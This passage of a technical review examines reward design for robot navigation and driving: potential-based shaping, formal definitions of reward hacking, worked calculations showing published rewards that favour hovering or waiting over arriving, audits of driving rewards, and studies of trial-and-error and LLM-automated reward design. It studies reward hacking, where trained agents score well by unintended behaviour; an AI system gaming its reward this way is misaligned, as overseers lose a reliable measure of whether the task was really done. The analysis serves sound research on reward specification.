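Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it can't affect which policy is best. Suppose γ is 0.9, the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and the robot is 4 metres away. It drives to 3 metres and back again. The first step earns 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3. The second earns 0.9 × (−4) + 3 = −0.6, or −0.54 after discounting. The loop therefore earns 0.76, the same as standing still for two steps. A robot that drives straight to the goal at 1 metre per step collects 4.0 in discounted shaping rewards, and so does one that makes the loop first. A robot that circles forever also collects 4.0 in the limit.

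This works only if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, including at a collision. If a designer leaves it at −3 for a crash 3 metres from the goal, crashes far from the goal are penalised more than crashes near it. The theorem then no longer applies to the reward, although the preference may be sensible.

*Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL* uses both kinds of distance term. Its two-wheeled robot loses 0.38 at every step for each metre of remaining distance, a term that depends on the robot's position, while its car-like robot earns 2.03 for each metre it moves closer. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of legged locomotion, draws the same distinction between rewarding a good state directly and rewarding an improvement.

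The car's term differs from the exact potential form only in leaving out γ. With $d$ and $d'$ as the distances before and after a step,

$$d-d' = \left(d-\gamma d'\right)-(1-\gamma)\,d'.$$

The first bracket is proper shaping, and the remainder is a small penalty for being far away. With the paper's γ of 0.995 and weight of 2.03, this penalty is about 0.01 per metre at each step. The car also loses 0.10 per step, so it never gains reward by standing still.

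Potential-based terms cannot change the optimal policy, so designers cannot use them to express a preference about how the robot should drive. If the designers of the two-wheeled robot turned its clearance term into a potential, the robot would no longer gain by lingering in open space, but the term would also stop favouring routes that keep away from walls. Any term that describes behaviour the designers want has to stay outside the potential, where the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

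The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. A badly chosen potential can slow learning, and an algorithm such as DDPG may fail to find the optimal policy with or without shaping.

### When two rewards rank policies in opposite order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem that the bicycle illustrates. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

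$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

Let $J_1$ be the training reward and $J_2$ the true objective. The two are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises $J_1$ but lowers $J_2$. If no such pair of policies exists, they are unhackable, and raising one never lowers the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it forms an unhackable pair with the owner's true reward. If it counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer those two clean. Leaving tasks out is safe here only when the omitted tasks together matter no more than any single included task.

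In navigation, even the sparse reward of 1 for arriving can be hackable. Suppose one policy always reaches its goal but takes 60 seconds, while another takes 10 seconds but crashes half the time. At five steps a second and a discount factor γ of 0.995, the slow policy has an average return of 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22, and the fast one has 0.5 × 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39. Discounting makes the fast policy score higher, even though the reward is for exactly the true objective, arriving at the goal.

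Skalse and colleagues proved that such conflicts are nearly unavoidable. If the set contains all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank the policies in the same order or one of them ranks all policies equally. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If two rewards weight these visits differently, their returns increase in different directions, so some small change in the visits raises one return and lowers the other. A sufficiently rich set of policies contains that change.

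The result still holds for the set of all policies within some small margin of the optimum, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. For a finite set of policies, however, every reward can be paired with an unhackable one that is neither equivalent to it nor trivial. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to prevent hacking by limiting which policies are possible, limiting the optimisation, or not relying on reward at all.

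This result is weaker for a particular robot than it sounds. The definition also counts cases where a policy does well at the task but scores badly on the training reward. Training is unlikely to find a complicated policy of that kind, so it does little harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition particularly strict, and proves a repaired reward unhackable relative to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. Skalse and colleagues prove their results for finite environments, whereas a robot's position is continuous, and they stress that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur. The result rules out a general assurance that a shaped navigation reward is safe to maximise, but whether training goes wrong in a given case is an empirical question.

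### Tasks that no single reward expresses

A reward function can make almost any single behaviour optimal, a result that Skalse and colleagues credit to Leike and colleagues (2018). If the designer already knows the right action in every state, the reward can be 1 for that action and 0 for all others. This method has little practical use, because a designer with that knowledge wouldn't need to train a policy.

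A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on what happened earlier. A designer may regard several policies as equally acceptable and all others as worse, or may want to rank policies or whole trajectories. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that each of these three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward captures.

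Their second example of such a task translates easily to a robot. Suppose a robot has to pass two pillars, one on its left and the other on its right, and the designer doesn't mind which is which. The acceptable behaviours are LR and RL, and the unacceptable ones are LL and RR. A reward that depends on position can give one amount for each side of the first pillar and one for each side of the second. The return is the sum of two such amounts, so

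$$V(LR)+V(RL)=V(LL)+V(RR).$$

If both acceptable behaviours scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which no choice of rewards can achieve. Abel and colleagues give "always move the same direction" in a grid as another case.

The difficulty disappears if the state also includes the side on which the robot passed the first pillar. Path following depends on the same kind of addition. Where a route crosses itself, the correct way out depends on which waypoints the robot has already reached, and its position alone doesn't reveal that. The software used by Chiang and colleagues keeps a list of unreached waypoints and measures the distance to the first one. The reward can then be Markov because the environment stores the robot's progress.

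Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Some of the sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became more different. They warn that such trends may not hold in other environments. They also wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward, whenever one exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The algorithm needs a finite environment and a full statement of which policies are acceptable, and nobody has either for an office robot.

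Some of their counterexamples matter less than others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that one involves a preference between two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. A designer loses nothing by being unable to express such a preference. This objection does not apply to the pillar example, because there the robot does behave differently.

Abel and colleagues also show that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. This result is more relevant to navigation, because designers normally write one reward and then use the policy in buildings they haven't seen, so a reward that is right for the training floor may be wrong elsewhere.

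*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards, kept separate, can describe any set of deterministic policies. For the pillars, the designer only needs to count left and right passes separately and require at least one of each.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Abel and colleagues set aside how the robot learns. They note that a reward can define the task and can also leave "bread crumbs" that make the task easier to learn, and they study only its first role. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, started from the learner instead. They separated the designer's measure of success, $G$, from the reward $R$ that the learner receives, and defined the optimal reward as the one that leads this particular learner to the most success:

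$$R^{*}=\arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}\left[G(\text{behaviour of the learner trained on }R)\right].$$

If $G$ can be written as a reward, no other reward would work better for a learner with unlimited experience, memory and computing power. A limited learner may do better with a different reward. For example, a designer may care only about arrival, but have a robot that can plan only five steps, or one metre, ahead. With a reward of 1 for arriving, all the robot's plans score the same until it is within a metre of the goal. A reward for getting closer lets it cross an open hall.

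AutoRL tries to find $R^{*}$ directly by searching over reward weights. The learner is DDPG with 5 million training steps and a fixed network, and $G$ is the true objective. On the training floor, the P2P policy from AutoRL scored 0.90 on the true objective and the hand-tuned policy scored 0.54. For PF, the scores were 0.56 and 0.26. These comparisons also include AutoRL's search over network sizes, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the reward.

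The optimal-reward argument implies that published reward weights should be read as settings that worked for a particular learner. AutoRL's collision weight of −0.12 was part of a combination that trained DDPG to drive well, and it doesn't show that the designers thought collisions were unimportant. The same weights could be a poor choice for a stronger learner, which might find a way to earn more reward that DDPG missed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of methods that write and revise rewards automatically, describes a practical trade-off in which a reward that is easy to learn from may be a poor match for what the designers want, while one that matches it well may be too sparse to learn from.

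### Two rewards under which waiting scores higher

The published navigation rewards can be used to test these ideas. The calculations below are not in either Google paper and only combine the published numbers.

The AutoRL weights can make standing still in open space more rewarding than arriving, and so can the P2P weights from *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL*. Suppose a robot stands still 1 metre from its goal and 2 metres from the nearest obstacle. Each step gives

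$$-0.43-0.38\times 1+0.67\times 2=+0.53.$$

With a discount factor of 0.995, 500 such steps add up to about 97. The bonus for arriving is 62. A robot that drives in at full speed comes within the 0.25-metre goal radius after four steps, and its return is about 64 with the other reward terms included. Waiting beside the goal therefore gives a return about 50% higher than reaching it.

The result depends strongly on how much room there is.

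| Distance to nearest obstacle | Reward per step while waiting | Return from waiting 500 steps | Return from driving to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | −0.14 | −26 | 61 |
| 1.7 m | +0.33 | 60 | 63 |
| 2 m | +0.53 | 97 | 64 |
| 3 m | +1.20 | 220 | 67 |

In a corridor 2 metres wide, the robot can never be more than 1 metre from a wall, and arriving earns clearly more reward than waiting, whereas in a lobby waiting earns more. The same reward favours the intended behaviour in some parts of a building but not in others. Abel and colleagues identified this problem for rewards used in several environments.

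The calculation assumes that the clearance term has no upper limit in this range, that arrival ends the episode, and that episodes last 500 steps, as in the AutoRL paper. A robot that waited 99 seconds and then drove to the goal would collect a total reward of about 102 and also count as a success, but the policy can't learn to do this because it doesn't receive the time as an input.

In path following, all the rewards are negative, and the robot does best by losing as little as possible. On a straight route, the next waypoint is 2.19 metres away when the robot has just reached the previous one, and 0.37 metres away when it reaches the next. At constant speed the average distance is 1.28 metres, so driving costs on average

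$$0.035+0.910\times 1.28=1.20$$

per step. If the robot stops 0.38 metres from a waypoint, just too far away to reach it, each step costs 0.38. Over a 500-step episode, hovering there costs about 70. Driving at 1 m/s costs the same over a route of about 14 metres. On longer routes, hovering scores higher.

This again assumes that finishing the route ends the episode, and that the route stays more than 0.534 metres from any wall. The AutoRL paper doesn't give a discount factor for path following, so the 0.995 comes from the P2P policy in the PRM-RL paper. Without discounting, the break-even length rises to about 32 metres. Noise would also soon make a robot hovering 1 cm outside the reach radius drift into it. If the robot keeps 0.6 metres away to be safe, hovering earns more reward only on routes longer than about 23 metres.

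Near walls, the incentive to stay put is much stronger. Chiang and colleagues tested their robot in a corridor only 0.3 metres wider than the robot, so every step inside it incurred the clearance penalty of 4.77. Under the same assumptions, hovering at the entrance scores higher than driving through any such corridor longer than about 2.4 metres, but the robot drove through the test corridor all four times.

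Chiang and colleagues report no hovering. Their PF policy completed 98.7% of its simulated test routes, whose ends were at least 35 metres apart, so it can't have hovered often. The evidence for the PRM-RL policy is less direct. The PRM-RL paper doesn't describe hovering either, though it lists "pathologies of the local policy" among its failure modes without explaining the phrase there. Its roadmap normally includes an edge only if the policy completes at least 90% of 20 simulated attempts, so if the policy hovered at some spot in a lobby, the edge leading there would be missing.

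In the AutoRL paper, the best path-following policy after the reward search lost some of its performance later in training. Chiang and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses skills it learned earlier. A gradual drift towards hovering would produce the same drop in the true objective. The training return would distinguish the two, because it would fall with forgetting and rise with hovering. The effect disappeared after the network search, which fits forgetting somewhat better, since the reward had not changed.

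### What else carries the designers' intentions

Reinforcement learning often starts from the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. Applied to a robot, it suggests that the reward function fully specifies the desired behaviour. The path-following (PF) policy is hard to reconcile with this, because it drives to the end of long routes even though hovering would earn more reward.

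Several other design decisions help to explain why:

- Termination rules make a collision final. In the PRM-RL paper's training maps, entering a margin around each obstacle also ends the episode, so the maps themselves enforce some clearance.
- Action limits cap the forward and reverse speeds, so no reward term has to discourage speeding. For the car-like robot, the PRM-RL paper discourages reversing through a reward term instead.
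- The sensors and other inputs determine which distinctions a policy can learn. The PF policy receives only the next two waypoints, so it usually can't tell a route with 10 metres left from one with 100. It therefore can't learn to finish short routes and hover on long ones.
- The training map is so small that the two ends of a route are at most 29 metres apart in a straight line. Many training routes were probably short enough for driving to score higher than hovering.
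- Selection by the true objective rejects rewards that produce bad policies. If one of AutoRL's 1,000 trials produced a policy that hovered, it would have reached few waypoints and lost to the others.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes some reward hacking to a flawed reward and some to an environment that permits too much, but it treats the boundary as fuzzy because the reward and the environment together specify the task. Wang and colleagues' collision budget supports this view, since it improved the policy without changing the reward.

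Mathematically, all of this can largely be rewritten as reward, as a defender of the reward hypothesis could argue, at least if the environment's state records what the task requires. A speed limit, for example, is equivalent to an enormous penalty for speeding. But the two differ considerably in training. A limit on the actions holds from the first step without learning, whereas a policy has to learn from experience to avoid a penalty and may still incur it when something else is worth more.

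Selecting by the true objective also has a weakness, because people specified that objective too. In path following it counts only waypoints, and about 1.08 of the 1.82 metres between neighbouring waypoints lie outside the reach radius of both. In that gap the robot can leave the route, go through an open doorway and come back, and still get a full score. The objective also doesn't measure speed, smoothness or near misses. The hand-tuned PF policy of Chiang and colleagues twirled as it drove, switching between forward and reverse, and still completed 88.3% of its routes.

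The training reward includes some of what the true objective leaves out. It penalizes distance to the next waypoint at every step, which discourages detours, and it penalizes being close to walls. But AutoRL selects whichever reward leads to the most waypoints reached, so it would have selected weaker penalties if they had led to more.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows how far a measure of success can be from what people want. The study scored policies for simulated humanoid robots using the reward supplied with the benchmark. Nine of the 67 learned policies scored above 75%, but the only two human raters, both of them authors, judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies scored about as well, one by hopping backwards on a walking task and the other by rocking in place when it was supposed to crawl.

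### Setting a bound instead of a weight

A designer who wants few collisions normally has to choose a penalty. The right penalty is hard to judge, because it is an exchange rate between collisions and everything else in the reward. Skalse and colleagues name constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative. Its usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the designer defines a separate cost $c$ and a limit $b$:

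$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]\le b.$$

Suppose the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, a collision ends the episode, and the cost isn't discounted. The expected cost is then the probability of a collision, and the designer can require it to stay below a limit such as 1%. That limit is much easier to discuss with a building's owner than a weight of −57.9.

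Many training methods solve the problem by turning the constraint back into a penalty,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ J_r(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_c(\pi)-b\right),$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected return and the expected cost. They raise λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lower it when the policy has room to spare. Here λ is simply a collision weight, so part of what the constraint adds is an automatic way to set it.

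A constraint can also specify behaviour that no fixed penalty can. Suppose a robot can take a fast route through a crowd, with a return of 10 and a 4% chance of collision, or a slow route with a return of 6 and no risk. The fast route scores higher if the collision penalty is below 100, and the slow route scores higher if it is above 100. If the chance of collision is instead limited to 1%, the best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time, for an average return of 7. This mixture ties with both pure policies at a penalty of exactly 100, but no penalty makes it the single best choice.

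This robot meets the limit on average but may not be wanted, because on one trip in four it drives into the crowd, where it has a 4% chance of hitting someone. The pillar task has the same problem. Requiring an average of at least one pass on each side rules out LL and RR as fixed policies, but a robot that flips a coin at each pillar meets both requirements and still passes both pillars on the same side half the time. A bound on an expected cost limits the average over many episodes but doesn't guarantee anything about a single episode.

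A constraint also restricts only what its cost function measures. If the cost function counts only collisions, a robot that hovers beside its goal without hitting anything satisfies the constraint. To rule out hovering, the designer would also have to constrain arrival, for example by requiring the robot to reach its goal in at least 95% of episodes. That brings back the difficulty of sparse rewards, because an untrained robot almost never arrives.

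## Audits and user studies of hand-written rewards

Theory shows that a reward can easily favour the wrong behaviour, but not how often hand-written rewards do. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) investigated this for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. The 19 papers they reviewed were all those on reinforcement learning for driving that they found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They picked ten arbitrarily for closer study and wrote to the authors for missing details.

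### Eight checks on a reward function

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks, most of which can be applied to the written reward without any training runs. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping: the reward encourages a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
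| Preference order: the reward ranks two trips differently from how people would | 7 of 9 rank a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance: the reward favours driving even when crashes are frequent | All 9 tolerate more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
| Learnable loophole: a trained policy does something unwanted that the reward encourages | One case, a car in a racing game that always kept to the middle of the track |
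| Missing outcomes, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant terms that measure the same outcome twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description of the reward, discount factor, termination rule or time step | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues follow the standard textbooks in advising against shaping, saying that a reward should "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". One of the rewards penalises changing lanes, which is usually sensible but discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Eight of the ten rewards they studied closely included shaping. None of those eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping would.

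The preference check compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress. It subtracts 0.00002 for a crash that wrecks the car and another 2 for ending up outside the lane. On a 1 km trip, the crash scores 501 and the parked car scores 0. Knox and colleagues could test nine of their ten rewards this way. Only two rank the parked car higher, and they are the only two of the ten without shaping.

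### The crash risk that a reward implies

Even a reward that ranks the parked car above the crash may tolerate a great deal of crashing. To measure this, Knox and colleagues work out how many successful trips per crash would make driving score the same as staying parked. If $G$ is the total undiscounted reward of a trip, that number is

$$N=\frac{G_{\text{parked}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{parked}}}.$$

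The most cautious of the nine rewards comes from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second, 0.1 for each step in which the car accelerates, and $1000\,(v^2+0.5)$ for a collision at $v$ metres per second. LeTS-Drive's trips took 29.6 seconds and included 18.2 accelerations on average. Knox and colleagues assume a trip is 40 metres long, which gives an average speed of 1.35 m/s, about walking pace.

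- A successful trip scores −29.6 for time and −1.8 for acceleration, or −31.4.
- A parked car loses 0.1 per step until the limit of 120 seconds, for a total of −120.
- A trip that ends in a crash halfway scores −14.8 for time, −0.9 for acceleration and −2,326 for the collision, or about −2,342.

This gives $N = 2{,}222/88.6 \approx 25$. A policy that crashes once for every 25 successful trips is therefore as good as a parked car under this reward, and one that crashes slightly less often is better. Counting the half trip that ends in the crash, this comes to one collision per 1.02 km. (The paper prints −515.71 for the crash, which leaves out the speed term, but its final figure matches −2,342.)

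Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American drives about 2,000 times as far per collision as LeTS-Drive's reward allows. The comparison is rough, because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police and cover all kinds of road, while LeTS-Drive's task is a short stretch of crowded street. Even so, the collision penalty would have to be about 2,000 times higher to close the gap. The other reward that passed the preference check, for crossing intersections, allows a collision every 110 metres.

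### From roads to corridors

The same calculation applies to indoor robots. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.03 times the progress towards it, with penalties of 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an obstacle. The calculation assumes that the goal is 10 metres away, progress is measured in metres, and a collision ends the episode. It leaves out the penalties for turning and for coming close to people, which are small enough to ignore.

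| Trip | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | +1.30 |
| Hits an obstacle halfway | +0.10 |
| Stays where it is | 0 |
| Hits a person halfway | −0.35 |

Hitting an obstacle scores higher than staying put, and hitting a person scores lower. But $N$ is only 0.27 for collisions with people, so the robot could hit nearly four people per successful trip, or one about every 8 metres, before staying put scored higher.

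A heavier collision penalty isn't always enough to make crashing score worse than waiting. The reward in *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL* has a collision penalty of 57.9, and under it, swerving into the wall of the 8-metre corridor scored about −79. Standing still at the start for 500 steps scores about −1,570, or −580 with the paper's discount factor, because the reward penalises distance from the goal at every step. The same reward made waiting too attractive in a lobby close to the goal, so a collision weight can be too small in one place while another term causes too much waiting elsewhere.

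The arithmetic in these audits applies to robots better than the judgement that the rewards fail. Nearly everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash. But a robot moving at 1 m/s has about 1/280 of the kinetic energy per kilogram of a car at 60 km/h, and many owners would accept a scraped skirting board in exchange for a robot that moves. The risk check also needs a human standard for comparison. Road statistics provide one for cars, but the owner of an office robot would have to choose an acceptable collision rate, and would probably choose very different rates for walls and for people. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation* does give collisions with walls and with people separate penalties.

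### The terms in navigation rewards

*Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes goal, collision and time as the essential components of navigation rewards in the literature, with weights that vary. Hoseinnezhad gives a template with a bonus for arrival and penalties for collision, distance and the squared size of the action, but does not assign numerical values to the four weights.

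| Reward | Arrival and collision | Nearness or progress | Time | Clearance | Smoothness or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoseinnezhad, template | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* | yes | yes | no | people only | yes |
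| He and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Chiang and colleagues, P2P | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All five use arrival, collision and some measure of distance, but only two include time. The sample is small, but it suggests that navigation researchers agree much more on which terms to include in a reward than on how to weight them.

When papers explain a reward term, they often say that it helps the robot learn. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) adds credit for closeness to the goal even when an episode ends in a collision or a timeout, so that failed episodes still provide a useful signal. This also raises the score of a crash halfway relative to staying at the start, a comparison that most of the driving rewards got wrong. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) rejected a range of −1 to 0 for step-by-step rewards because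 it might teach the policy to crash immediately. It also penalises distance from a reference path, but to make the robot predictable rather than to help it learn.

Several teams have found ways to reward progress without encouraging the circling seen with the bicycle. *GLST* (2026) rewards the robot only when it gets closer to the goal than it has been before, so driving the same metre twice adds nothing. The paper acknowledges that the robot still collects this reward while driving into a dead end. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), which trains a robot arm, rewards getting closer without penalizing moving away, as the bicycle's reward did, but it also penalizes distance at every step. With the default weights of 1 for both terms, moving back and forth scores the same as holding still at the nearer point, and a small penalty on movement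 makes holding still score higher. Doubling the progress weight to speed up learning could make swinging back and forth the higher-scoring behaviour.

Explanations of the weights are harder to find. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation* uses a base reward that also appears in three earlier papers. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots* lets the reward amounts depend on the robot, the avoidance distance and the environment. When Knox and colleagues asked driving researchers about their rewards, all eight teams that answered had adjusted their weights or terms until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. For behaviour around people, it's also unclear what to adjust the weights towards. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* compares more than 100 works and finds no standard social metrics.

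### Experts designing rewards by trial and error

Trial and error is normal elsewhere too. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. They then studied the consequences in a task small enough to compute the best policy exactly.

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with some walls, with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps the agent can move, eat or drink. Eating works only if the agent isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step. The true objective is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

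Thirty people took part in the study. Most were PhD students, and the rest were master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. All had used or researched reinforcement learning, or had passed a course covering it in depth. They had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and a top-ten agent earned a $10 bonus. All the available algorithms could learn directly from the true objective, but 97% of participants shaped the reward.

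Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the true objective as the best possible policy. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants wrote a reward whose best policy fails in at least one layout, even though they knew the layout could change.

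Most participants (83%) chose the four rewards by judging how good each state was. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, +0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and +1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting +0.3 at every step, even though the ranking of states sounds reasonable. The agent keeps accumulating reward by staying put, as it does under navigation rewards that favour waiting near the goal. Only 30% of participants mentioned accumulation.

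### Rewards that suit only one learner

A reward can also be overfit, meaning that it works well with the algorithm used to design it but poorly with others. Booth and colleagues trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true objective. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. Agreement between the rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

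One reward function gave −1 in three of the states and +0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty. Agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.8 were free of hunger for roughly 94,000 steps over all of training, compared with about 13,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.99. Each figure is an average over 1,000 runs.

Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that study participants had written. Agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 and was highest between PPO and A2C, which are related. For both, the best reward was the true objective.

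These correlations probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because averages over ten runs are noisy and noise pulls correlations towards zero. Many of the 5,196 rewards were also combinations that no designer would choose, and a poor reward may fail for different reasons in different settings. But the largest differences remained on retesting. One reward had scored 232,055 with DDQN, a form of deep Q-learning, and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, still a ninefold difference.

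In the user study, Booth and colleagues count 15 of 22 participants (68%) as having overfit their reward. A participant counted if a reward they had tried and abandoned beat the one they submitted by at least 20,000 steps with at least one of three standard algorithms. Over 5,000 episodes, that averages 4 steps out of 200 per episode. The test doesn't take into account which algorithm the participant had chosen, so someone who picked the right reward for their own algorithm could still count as having overfit. The 68% therefore shows that these rewards transferred poorly to other algorithms, but it doesn't show that the participants chose badly for their own.

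### Automating the loop

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* breaks the process into five stages. A model writes several candidate rewards as code, and some methods then check the code for errors. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward, and the system evaluates the policies and selects one or more rewards to revise. In a single round on a task where a robot arm presses a button, a method called Eureka generated eight rewards, and the policies trained on them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time.

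The study compares six published methods and tests 30 design choices on nine tasks. Only four choices clearly help. Three concern feedback: summarising it, ranking rewards by task success, and showing the model its last four attempts. The fourth is keeping the checkpoint where the policy scored highest on the reward it was trained on. Additional rounds bring diminishing gains, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

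Automation also depends on how the system judges success. The two human raters largely agreed on whether a policy had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). The benchmark's score correlated well with their completion ratings for simple arm tasks (0.78) but poorly for humanoid robots (0.26). In one assistive task, a policy scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video, so a human or AI model judging only the footage could easily miss this. None of the tasks involves a wheeled robot, but the same problem could arise with near misses and hard braking in navigation.

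### The case for tuning a reward to its learner

An engineer could reply that adjusting a reward until the robot drives well is ordinary iteration, and that nobody needs that reward to work with another algorithm. The optimal-reward argument supports this reply, and AutoRL automates the same process. Booth and colleagues criticise AutoRL for not going far enough. They argue that because the best reward depends on the rest of the setup, fixing the reward before searching over network sizes may be worse than searching over both together.

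This reply works if the team tests the finished policy against a separate measure of success. Both groups of auditors accept this. Knox and colleagues allow trial and error for shaping terms, and Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm.

Tuning a reward works less well when the reward is also the measure of success, because comparisons then favour the algorithm used during tuning. The learner may also change after tuning. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the policies they used to choose the reward, which gives it more time to learn to exploit loopholes in the reward.

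Tuning can also change the task. In preliminary runs of *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, episodes ended at the first collision, and one version of the policy came to collide in 100% of them. The final design therefore lets the arm pass through obstacles, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. This was a practical way to keep the paper's comparison meaningful, but the arm can now reach its goal by a physically impossible route. For policies that fail to learn under heavy penalties, Knox and colleagues instead suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

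Rewards can also fail in new environments, as did the 11 that worked only in the easier layout of Hungry Thirsty. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the environments the designer had in mind. The method infers which true objectives could have led to that reward, and plans cautiously where those objectives conflict. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people write a separate reward for each environment, and the method infers a shared objective from those rewards.

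*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments that reveal a reward's faults, so the designer can correct them before deployment. Some useful environments didn't look difficult, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the simulated vehicle crashed. The method recovered good rewards faster than choosing environments at random or by difficulty. However, the designers in this test were also simulated, and real designers may correct a reward less consistently.

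### Written rewards and trained behaviour

An audit finds behaviour that a reward would favour, but a trained policy may never discover it. Under AutoRL's published weights, a crash can score higher than a successful drive, yet the policy reached its goal in 89% of tests in new buildings. Knox and colleagues likewise found no catastrophic loopholes among the trained driving policies. They suggest that designers noticed any such behaviour during trial and error and changed the reward until it disappeared. If so, the published rewards are those that worked with a particular algorithm and amount of training, and their faults may cause harm if either changes.

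The audit also can't show why policies crashed. A policy may crash because its reward makes crashing worthwhile, or because it hasn't yet learned to avoid obstacles. Comparing the trained policy's return with that of a safer policy would help distinguish these causes, but only three of the eight closely studied papers with shaped rewards reported returns.

Passing an audit is limited evidence too. The preference check compares only the trips someone thought of and relies on people knowing which trip they prefer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the check into a score for how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's, but warns that the score may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person wants. A reward can also rank every trip correctly and still produce a policy that drives badly, because a correct ranking doesn't guarantee that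 the algorithm can learn from the reward.

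## Simulation experiments that change the reward

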